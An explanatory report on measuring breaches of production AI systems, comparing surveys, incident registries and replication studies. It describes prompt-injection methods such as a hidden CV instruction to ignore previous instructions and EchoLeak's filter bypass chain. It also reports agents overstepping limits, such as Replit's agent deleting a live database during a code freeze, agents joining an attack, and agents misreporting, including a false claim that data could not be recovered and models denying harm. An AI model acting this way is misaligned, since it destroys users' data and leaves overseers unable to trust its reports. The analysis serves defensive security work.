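# How often production AI systems will be breached, and which security controls to put first

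## What counts as a breach of an AI system in production?

A production AI system is an AI model in live use inside an organisation, together with the data, tools, accounts and software connected to it. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. Companies use these systems to answer customers, search internal documents and write code. A breach is a security incident in which someone or something actually accessed, disclosed, altered or destroyed data or systems without authorisation. People who publish figures on "AI breaches" count quite different things, so their figures are hard to interpret without knowing what each one includes.

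### What runs in production

The model is only one component of an AI system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also includes the prompts, the retrieval software that fetches documents, the memory, the tool interfaces, the monitoring and the human operators. This broad definition affects breach counts because it covers breaches that don't involve the model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) mentions one in which a fault in open-source software underneath ChatGPT leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details, although the model did nothing unusual.

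A plain chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as database queries or emails, and carries them out through tools. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts issued joint guidance on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists an agent's parts as the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model reads its task and outputs a request to use a tool, the surrounding software executes the request, and the result goes back into the model's input. This cycle can repeat without a person reviewing any step. So, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, a manipulation that would make a chatbot produce objectionable text can become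 a command to read, write, send or execute.

Developers used to write a separate connection for every tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI models to data sources and tools. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a company exposes its data through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client. This makes it easy to connect an agent to the customer database, the mailbox and the code repository, which is the purpose of the standard and also the security concern. Aaron Lord, an analyst at the research firm Gartner (2026), says MCP was built to put interoperability, ease of use and flexibility first.

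### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection is the placing of text in a system's input to make the model follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the tool, because the recruiter feeds the CV in. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types into the system.

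Web developers met a similar problem decades ago in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. The cure is a parameterised query, which passes the field to the database engine as a value that the engine never interprets as a command. David C argues that developers can't apply such a cure to an LLM. The developer's instructions and the candidate's CV arrive as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to give that part less authority. Both measures make a successful injection less likely, but neither creates a boundary that the software enforces.

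Three independent researchers have tried to turn this into a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and that the token "send" becomes the same vector whether the company's developer wrote it or a stranger did. Suppose someone sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The best possible guesser errs with probability

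P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce representations with the same distribution and 1 if the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best guesser is still wrong once in a hundred times. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The theorem's weak point is an unproven assumption about the model's deeper layers. In those layers, the vector for "send" has absorbed information from the surrounding text, and a model could in principle represent trusted and untrusted text entirely separately. Pant and colleagues assume that this does not happen. The assumption seems reasonable given how regularly attacks work, but even if it holds, the theorem rules out only perfect prevention and gives no attack rate. A system that failed once in a billion emails would still fall short of perfect prevention. The theorem also does not cover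 designs in which separate software, outside the model, decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

### Two cases from 2025

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found that they could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, by emailing its user. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes several defences that had to fail in a row. The email's hidden instructions got past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions, and wrote sensitive data into a type of link that its redaction missed. Copilot's security policy blocked requests to unknown domains, so the attack used an approved Microsoft Teams address, and a Microsoft service delivered the data to the attacker's server.

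Accounts differ on whether the victim had to be using Copilot at the time. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot scanning email in the background. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public disclosures about agents, says Copilot retrieved the email during a conversation the user had started. The usual label, "zero-click", is safest to read as meaning that the victim never clicks on anything malicious.

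Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw and said that no customers were affected. It hosts the service, so it is well placed to know, but it also has an interest in reporting no harm. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page repeats the statement, even though Aim sells protection against such attacks and would have gained from reporting a victim. Still, the lack of known exploitation doesn't prove that none occurred, because thefts of this kind can leave few traces on the victim's side. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent, named Shadowleak, in which the stolen data would have left from the provider's servers, so the customer's own monitoring might have shown nothing.

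The second case caused harm without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing, but after nine days it deleted the live database. By SaaStr's own account, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then output a false claim that the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin restored it himself.

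The agent's apology for its "catastrophic failure", quoted in Fortune (2025), was prominent in press coverage, but it is generated text and poor evidence of what caused the failure. SaaStr's more useful diagnosis is that development and live use shared a single database, which the agent could write to. The freeze was only a request in the prompt. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's *Production databases* documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy.

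### Flaw, demonstration, incident, breach

EchoLeak was a vulnerability, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. Aim's working attack was a demonstration, because it proved that the weakness could be exploited but harmed no one. A security incident is any event that harms or endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. Something must have happened to an organisation's actual system, even if only an attack that a filter stopped, so an unpatched flaw alone is not an incident. A breach is an incident in which unauthorised access, disclosure, change or destruction actually took place.

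By that definition, the Replit deletion was a breach, because the agent destroyed live data that it had no authorisation to touch. Nobody broke in, so a survey respondent asked about "breaches" might well leave such an event out. The cause was a no-attacker failure, meaning harm done by an agent's own action where nobody attacked it. The deletion also caused realised harm, meaning a consequence suffered by a real party, even though the records were recovered.

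People constantly mix up the labels. The EchoLeak paper's title describes a "real-world" exploit, but the paper reports no exploitation in the wild, and Kumar and colleagues code the event as demonstrated only. Of the 487 records in their registry, 285 are disclosures of flaws or research demonstrations, and only 5 of those 285 involved realised harm. A count that treated all 487 records as "incidents" would therefore consist mostly of security researchers' work.

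The count should also exclude attacks that use AI against ordinary systems. If a criminal gets into a company's payroll server with phishing emails written by a language model, the criminal has breached the payroll server, not an AI system. Moia and colleagues likewise limit their review to attacks on LLM systems and leave out misuse. Headline statistics on "AI-related" or "AI-driven" attacks often combine attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. A company can suffer the second kind without running any AI system, and restricting its own agents would do nothing to prevent it.

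### Three conditions for theft

EchoLeak depended on a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* a few days after EchoLeak was disclosed. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing, because the agent then has no sensitive data to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or has no way to send the data out.

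The three conditions are easier to meet than they look. An email inbox counts as untrusted content because anyone can write to it. Loading an image from a web address counts as external communication because the address itself can carry data. Willison complains that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, so the combination arises without anyone designing it. He also cites GitHub's MCP server, which met all three conditions on its own because it could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and publish changes. Gartner now advises software leaders to treat any use that combines the three as a "no-go zone".

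That advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Even an ordinary customer-support agent meets all three conditions if it reads customer records and incoming email and can send replies. An attacker could email a delivery question and add a line telling the agent to look up another customer's address and order history and include them in its answer. If the model complies, its reply sends the data straight to the attacker. Restricting the agent to answering the sender does not help, because the attacker is the sender.

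The three conditions describe only data theft. The CV in David C's example corrupts a hiring decision without any data leaving the company. Replit's agent read no hostile text and needed only write access to do damage. The support agent could send one customer's records to another customer with a similar name, even with no attacker involved.

### Per organisation, per application, per action

Frequency is the expected number of incidents per system, or per organisation, in a year. The choice of unit can change the figure greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 20 applications like the support agent, each averaging 0.05 incidents and 100,000 actions a year. The frequency is then 0.05 per application and 1 per organisation, and the rate per action is one in two million. A vendor could correctly quote the rate per action while a journalist correctly quotes the frequency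 per organisation.

Surveys usually report a different measure, the share of organisations with at least one incident. If incidents strike the 20 applications independently, that share is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63% of such companies in a year. But the applications may well share a model and connectors. If every incident came from a common flaw that hit all 20 at once, only about 5% of companies would have any incidents in a year, and each of those would have 20. The expected number per company is 1 in both cases. Gartner's forecasts are shares of applications, and converting them into shares of companies requires knowing how many applications a company runs and how correlated incidents are across them.

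Two other common figures, attack success rates in tests and counts from registries, are not frequencies. A success rate is a probability per attempt. Converting it to a frequency requires multiplying it by the number of attempts a year, which a test cannot measure. Registry counts lack a denominator, since Kumar and colleagues do not know how many agents are running. They also enter a campaign with many victims as one record, and they warn against reading their shares as failure rates.

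Severity is the loss from one incident, in money or another stated measure. Expected annual loss is frequency multiplied by mean severity. The mean can be far from the typical loss. If nine incidents cost $10,000 each and the tenth costs $2 million, the median is $10,000 and the mean is $209,000. At one incident a year, the company's expected annual loss is therefore $209,000, although it would lose far less in most years.

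Security teams also use "severity" in a different sense, for a flaw's technical rating on a scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but there was no documented loss to customers.

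## How often do organisations report breaches of their AI systems?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations reporting a breach or incident in their AI systems ranges from 13% to 98%. Much of that spread seems to come from how the questions were worded. About a fifth of respondents report a "breach", while roughly half to two-thirds report an "incident" or an agent acting outside its permissions. The two highest figures come from a survey that also counted suspected incidents (88%) and one that asked about "disruptive" incidents (98%). Wording can't explain all of the spread, because another survey that included suspected cases found only 49.8%. As far as the sponsors disclose, none of the surveys drew a random sample of organisations running AI systems, so a security team can't use any of the figures directly as an annual rate.

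### The surveys

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the longest-running study each year, and IBM sponsors it. In the latest edition, more than 20% of 602 organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The share was 13% of 600 organisations the year before, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

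The other surveys are about agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, ran two for security vendors, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) for Zenity and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) for Token Security. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, ran one for the vendor Cequence Security. TechInformed covered it, as did Mascellino (2026) in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, ran its own, and ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* gives the results. Gravitee sells software for managing agents and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). It published one survey in February 2026, covered in IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight*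 (2026), and another in November, covered in DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026). The highest figure comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a study supported by Rubrik, which sells data recovery.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | What they reported | Sponsor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Ponemon | Breaches of March 2024 to February 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Breach of AI models or applications | IBM | 13% |
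| IBM and Ponemon | Breaches of March 2025 to February 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Breach targeting AI models or applications | IBM | Over 20% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an AI agent, past year | Zenity | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | "AI agent-related" incident, past 12 months | Token Security | 65% |
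| Economist Enterprise | December 2025 to January 2026 | 804 senior managers at large firms running agents | Disruptive agent-related incident, no period given | Rubrik | 98% |
| Gravitee, via IT Brief UK | Published February 2026 | 750 senior technology staff, US and UK | Experienced or suspected agent-related security or data privacy incident, past 12 months | Gravitee | 88% |
| EMA, via TechInformed | Published about September 2026 | 202 IT and security decision-makers | Agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, no period given | Cequence Security | 65% |
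| Salt Labs, via ITPro | Second half of 2026 | Over 380 security and technology professionals | Confirmed or suspected agent action that was not intended, expected or authorised, past 12 months | Salt Security | 49.8% |
| Gravitee, via DIGIT | Published November 2026 | 900 senior technology leaders, UK and US | Experienced agent-related security or privacy incident, past 12 months | Gravitee | 52% |

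### Where the 88% came from

Gravitee published the 88% figure in February 2026. Opinion Matters, a polling company, surveyed 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK, all in senior technology posts at organisations with more than 250 employees. The examples in Gravitee's release (Gravitee, 2026) include agents that exposed confidential data or deleted databases without permission, but also agents that acted on outdated or incomplete information, which may be no more than a wrong answer. Because the figure covers such a broad range of incidents and also counts suspected ones, it isn't comparable with IBM's and is a poor guide to how many firms had a breach.

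Nine months later the same company reported 52%. The real share is unlikely to have fallen that much, because firms were running many more agents by then. According to DIGIT, the proportion with more than 150 agents had risen from 7% in April to 16%. The drop more likely reflects a difference in what was counted, because DIGIT describes the November figure as covering incidents that firms "experienced" and doesn't mention suspected ones.

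Salt Labs' survey offers a rough check on whether one word could matter that much. A third of its respondents had found an unauthorised, hidden or misconfigured MCP server in the past year, and 54% had "confirmed or suspected" one. Including suspicions therefore multiplied the count by about 1.6. Dividing Gravitee's 88% by the same factor gives about 54%, close to the November result. The match may well be luck, since the factor comes from a different question and different respondents, but it shows that the change of wording could explain the drop.

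In the November figures, 52% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year, but 58% reported having to revoke an agent's access during a live security incident. Some of those revocations may have happened more than a year ago, or during incidents that an agent did not cause. If not, some respondents gave inconsistent answers, which would be a reason to treat the 52% as approximate too.

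### Incidents, scope violations and breaches

Two of the surveys produced a figure of 65%, but the agreement means very little. In EMA's survey, 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% reported a near miss, meaning that someone caught the agent's action before it did material harm. Near misses therefore make up more than half of EMA's figure, whereas everyone who reported an incident in the Token Security survey also reported material business impact. Perhaps the Token Security respondents counted only harmful events as incidents, or perhaps the answer options made it awkward to report no impact.

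The Token Security figures are also hard to reconcile with IBM's. Data exposure was the most common consequence, at 61%. If that is a share of the respondents with incidents, as seems likely, about 40% of all respondents' organisations exposed data through an agent within a year. That is nearly twice the rate of AI breaches that IBM found, even though IBM's sample included only organisations already known to have had a data breach. "Exposure" probably has a much broader meaning than "breach". It could include an agent showing an employee a salary file they should not have seen, whereas the breaches in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* each compromised between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

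Definitions also change when figures are repeated. The Cloud Security Alliance reported "AI agent-related incidents", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* called "cybersecurity incidents". In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions and 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive then described scope violations as routine for nine in ten organisations. That figure appears to count everyone outside the 8%, including people who may have answered "rarely" or "don't know".

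Scope violations are a poor proxy for breaches. A support agent that looks up a customer's whole order history when it only needed a delivery date has exceeded its scope, but there may be no harm if no data leaves the system. Counting scope violations would also miss some thefts. In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot retrieved documents it had permission to read, and the damage would have come from where the data went next.

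A vendor survey that used the word "breach" got a result close to IBM's. In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), one in five organisations reported at least one agent-related breach, mostly through prompt injection or data exposure. NeuralTrust sells AI security, so it had as much reason as Gravitee to publish a high number. This suggests that a survey's wording affects the result more than its sponsor does, although one small vendor survey isn't enough to confirm this.

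### Who answered, and who paid

Several of the surveys cover only firms that use agents or are close to doing so. Economist Enterprise surveyed managers at companies that had agents in operation and at least $500 million in annual revenue. Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* describes EMA's sample as organisations with 1,000 or more employees that were "deploying or evaluating" agents, so some may have had none in live use. In Salt Labs' sample, 86% used at least one agent. If the other 14% reported no rogue actions, the 49.8% that did report them make up about 58% of the firms using agents.

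Self-selection also affects the Cloud Security Alliance's online surveys, at least. Someone whose company has just had trouble with an agent is more likely to fill in a questionnaire about agent security than someone with nothing to report. This probably inflates the results, though nobody has measured by how much. A larger sample wouldn't help. With 418 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error on 65% would be about 5 percentage points, much smaller than the differences between surveys.

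On the other hand, respondents can't report what they haven't noticed. In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Only 1% of EMA's respondents were unsure whether an agent had ever acted out of scope, which is implausibly low given that 47% lacked an automated central inventory of their agents. In 2025, 8% of organisations told Ponemon that they did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI, which seems more realistic but may still be low.

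Detection may also explain why financial firms had the highest share of incidents in Gravitee's November survey, at 66%, despite comparatively strong controls. They may run more agents or attract more attackers, but a firm that watches its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. Comparing firms by reported incidents can therefore make well-secured firms look less secure than they are.

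The sponsors' influence is easiest to see in the conclusions. Token Security sells identity management for agents, and its chief executive concluded that agents are "a new type of identity". Zenity's product monitors agents as they run, and its chief executive concluded that "the risk lives in runtime". Rubrik sells recovery, and the study it supported recommends better recovery. Each could be right. Token Security and Zenity also paid for their surveys and helped write the questionnaires, although the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. A sponsor that helps write the questionnaire can get a useful number without falsifying anything, mainly by choosing what to ask about.

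### IBM's fifth is a fifth of breached firms

IBM's figure is the closest to a count of breaches, but its denominator is easy to misread. Ponemon recruited only organisations that had suffered a data breach, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) also notes. The 20% is therefore the share of breached organisations whose AI was involved. To get the share of all organisations, one would have to multiply it by the share that suffer such a breach in a year:

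share of all firms with an AI breach = share of firms breached × share of breached firms with an AI breach

Suppose, for illustration, that one firm in ten had a breach of the kind Ponemon studies in a given year. Then about 2% of all firms would have had an AI breach that year. If half of firms had such a breach, the figure would be 10%. Both estimates exclude AI breaches too small to get a firm into the study.

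"Breach" is also used a little loosely here, since only 60% of AI-related security incidents in 2025 led to compromised data and 31% to operational disruption. If each organisation had one such incident, roughly 8% of the breached organisations had data compromised through their AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications. Under that description, a failure that destroyed data without an attacker, such as the Replit deletion, would not count.

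Readers could easily mistake two other percentages in the study for the rate of AI breaches. One in four malicious breaches in the 2026 edition was "AI-enabled", meaning the attackers used AI, typically for deepfakes or malware. 43% of the organisations had a security incident involving "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff without the employer's approval. An employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot has leaked data, but nobody has breached a system the company runs.

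The rise from 13% to over 20% probably reflects a real increase, but its size is uncertain. If both samples had been random, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that wide. However, ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the 2026 edition, points out that Ponemon picks its sample by judgement, draws a new one every year and did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differ from those that did. Ponemon also warns that margins of error don't apply and that its sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. Some of the increase could come from a change in who took part, and some from wider use of AI, which gives attackers more systems to breach.

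### What official and industry statistics count

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official statistic from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has a much better sample. Ipsos surveyed a representative group of organisations between August and December 2025, and 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Phishing accounted for most of this. It affected 38% of businesses, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced nothing else. The 43% includes attempted email fraud, so it is a far broader measure than the share of firms that had data stolen.

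DSIT's summary has no separate figure for breaches of AI systems, but it does cover AI adoption. It reports that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and that 24% of that group had security practices for managing its risks. The other 76% were not all running AI without such practices, because some were only considering it.

If no more than 31% of UK businesses were using AI or moving towards it, then no more than 31% can have had a breach of their own AI systems, leaving aside tools that managers don't know about. The vendors' figures of 65% and 88% therefore can't describe businesses in general, most of which are very small. Large businesses are a fairer comparison, since Gravitee's respondents also came from organisations with more than 250 employees. Among large UK businesses, 69% reported a breach or attack of any kind, including phishing. Gravitee's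 figure of 88% is higher and covers only incidents with agents, so either many of those incidents were events that a security manager would not report to DSIT as a breach or attack, or Gravitee's respondents were an unusual group.

The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of breaches. Most of its percentages are shares of breaches, so it isn't designed to show how many firms are affected. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's announcement of this year's edition, gives no count of breached AI systems. It describes AI as a tool that attackers use to exploit software flaws faster, a source of leaks through unapproved tools, and the cause of growing automated web traffic.

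Verizon's data could still include breaches of AI systems under other names. In IBM's 2026 study, the most common causes of such breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). If a thief reached an agent's data through a supplier's faulty plug-in, an investigator might reasonably record a software vulnerability or a third-party breach. Attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and 48% involved a third party. Until such studies identify the AI systems involved, a low or missing count is weak evidence that such breaches are rare.

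### From a yearly share to a rate

The simplest way to convert a survey's yearly share into a frequency is to assume that events strike every organisation independently and at the same constant rate, λ per year. The probability of a year without any event is then e^−λ. The share with at least one is p = 1 − e^−λ, which rearranges to

λ = −ln(1 − p)

If 20% of organisations report at least one event, the formula gives a rate of 0.22 events a year. A share of 65% gives 1.05 and 88% gives 2.12. The rate is close to the share when the share is small but much higher when it is large, because many organisations have then had several events and a yes-or-no question counts each organisation once. The formula is very sensitive near 100%, where a survey error of one percentage point, from 98% to 99%, raises the rate from 3.9 to 4.6 events a year.

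The formula assumes that all organisations have the same rate of events, which is clearly false. When rates differ, the formula underestimates the average. Suppose three-quarters of organisations run no agents worth attacking and have no events, while the rest average 1.6 events a year. The share with at least one event is still 20%, but the average across all organisations is 0.40 events a year, nearly twice what the formula gives.

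DSIT's figures on cyber crime, a narrower category than breaches and attacks, show how large the formula's error can be. In the past year 19% of UK businesses were victims of at least one cyber crime, which the formula converts to 0.21 crimes per business. But victims averaged 19 crimes each, so the true average was about 3.6 per business, some 17 times higher. The median victim had only three, so a minority of businesses with very many crimes, nearly all of them phishing, raised the mean. The formula is much closer for crimes other than phishing. About 3% of businesses were victims of these, which converts to 0.03 crimes per business, while DSIT's estimate of 70,000 such crimes gives about 0.05. Nobody has published the equivalent count for AI systems, so it is unclear whether their breaches repeat as often as phishing or as rarely as other cyber crimes. A single poisoned document that an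 agent reads every morning could produce a long run of repeat events.

The formula also doesn't correct for weaknesses in the survey that supplies the share. The 1.05 is a rate of "AI agent-related incidents", a loose term, among people who chose to answer a questionnaire about agents. The 0.22 from IBM's data applies only to organisations that had already suffered a breach. With the invented one-in-ten figure from above, the rate for all organisations would be about 0.02 a year. EMA's 29% with measurable impact converts to 0.34 and looks like a better starting point for estimating losses, but the published results don't limit incidents to a 12-month period, so that figure could cover two years or more.

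## What do incident records show about causes and trends?

Public incident catalogues are a better source on causes than surveys because they describe what happened in each case, which survey answers rarely do. However, they can't show how often breaches occur. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm and found that 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. This is good evidence that agents can do serious damage without an attacker, but much weaker evidence that prompt injection is rare, because a company notices a deleted database more easily than a copied document.

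### What goes into the catalogues

The best-known catalogues cover AI harms of every kind. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which dates from 2020, before adding it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect news reports in several languages. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and the OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

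Neither total counts only breaches. Stanford HAI gives three example incidents: a chatbot that produced antisemitic posts, fraudsters who impersonated an actor with deepfakes, and scammers who cloned a shop's website. None of these involved a breach of a company's AI system. The OECD's software also counts many events more than once. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's records for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories, only three separate cases remained.

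Both catalogues rely heavily on press coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Neither catalogue is likely to include a leak that a small firm quietly fixes in its support agent.

The Agent Incident Registry covers only incidents involving AI agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, threat reports and legal records as well as the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records. Each has a quotation from a source they could open, which confirms that someone made the claim but not that it is true.

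### Why 24% is not a failure rate

In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those records (24%) involved realised harm. That doesn't mean a quarter of agent failures cause harm. The percentage depends almost entirely on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 56 | 44 |
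| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

The share therefore depends on how much researchers publish. One research site, embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site the share would be 31%, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%. If the site had published less, agents would have looked more dangerous even though the agents themselves were the same.

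The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Harm appears in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of records about fully autonomous agents, but most of this difference comes from the share of records that are disclosures and demonstrations, so it isn't strong evidence against autonomy. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 autonomous ones. In the remaining records, harm occurred in 6 of 7 cases with assistants and 30 of 33 with autonomous agents.

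Kumar and colleagues caution against treating these shares as failure rates because the number of agents in use is unknown, companies seldom report a control that worked, and press attention, regulation, adoption and research tools all change from year to year. The registry also can't show which controls work, since the sources for 390 of its 487 records contain nothing on how controls performed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, but they warn against an alarming reading of their data even though that warning is unlikely to help sales.

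### Harm without an attacker

Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, started with 253 incidents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI agents to compare each record with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, and sources contradicted another 2. In one of those 2, according to a headline, an AI agent deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The final catalogue has 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

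Most of the growth in incidents came from failures with no attacker, which rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Researchers demonstrated 89 of the 199 incidents on commercial products, and 76 of those demonstrations were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone in practice, 32 involved data loss, the most common result.

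The most common cause in those 72 incidents was a wrong target (23 cases), such as the wrong database or payment amount. In another 21 cases, the agent did roughly what its user had asked but took a high-impact step that a person would have needed permission for. One AI personal assistant was told only to suggest emails for deletion. It lost that instruction when it condensed its working text to save space, then deleted more than 200 emails. Some of the victims, like that assistant's user, were individuals, so the 72 are not a sample of corporate production systems.

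Attackers account for a larger share of harm in the Agent Incident Registry. They were involved in 44 of its 81 realised harms by generative agents, while 34 were failures with no attacker. The difference probably comes from the rules for inclusion. Wang and colleagues excluded agents with malicious owners and put 10 attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, while the registry has a category for misuse and goes back to 2022. Excluding criminals' agents makes sense for a company worried about its own agents, but the finding that 86% of real-world harm had no attacker depends on such choices. Some labels are also uncertain. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed with them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases.

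### Rebuilding the incidents

A report may blame a particular hazard, such as a database that development shares with the live site, when the agent would have done the damage anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore built a framework, ROGUE-AI, that recreates each incident offline in two versions. One contains the hazard that the report blames, and the other, the matched control, lacks only that hazard. For each model they estimate

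τ = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

where "do" means that the experimenters set the condition themselves. If τ is above zero, the hazard causes harm with that model.

In a replication of the Replit deletion, an agent is asked to fix a broken search feature. The project's tests run on the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes the live records. The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. A program checks the database afterwards, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account. Across the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

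Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions without it. This is strong evidence that the hazards cause the harm, because the task is the same in both versions, although in 7 replications the control differed in more than the hazard.

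ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 96 of its 108 replications (89%), but the five models in the main runs reproduced only 57 (53%). Older or weaker models reproduced another 23 without any change to the scenario, and 16 more worked after changes such as allowing more steps or adding a missing product detail. Some of the 89% therefore reflects mistakes that newer models no longer make. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set.

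The 18% to 33% range doesn't measure how often incidents happen in production either, because every incident session contained a known hazard and nobody knows how often a company's agents encounter one. The agents also ran in a simplified setting. Wang and colleagues tried ten of the destructive scenarios in two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, and each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. All the harm came from one scenario, in which the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals.

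Some incidents were too complex to recreate fully. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues could test only the coordination. Of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed, 11 posted requests for it when a configuration file listed a message board. When the file listed a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted.

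Wang and colleagues stress that all five models caused harm more often without an attacker than under prompt injection. Harm occurred in 20% to 31% of sessions without an attacker and in 0% to 28% of sessions with prompt injection. For DeepSeek's model, the difference was only one percentage point. But malicious or altered components, such as a plug-in that secretly copies emails to a stranger, caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions. When all attacks are combined, three of the five models caused harm more often with an attacker than without one.

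### Defences and warnings

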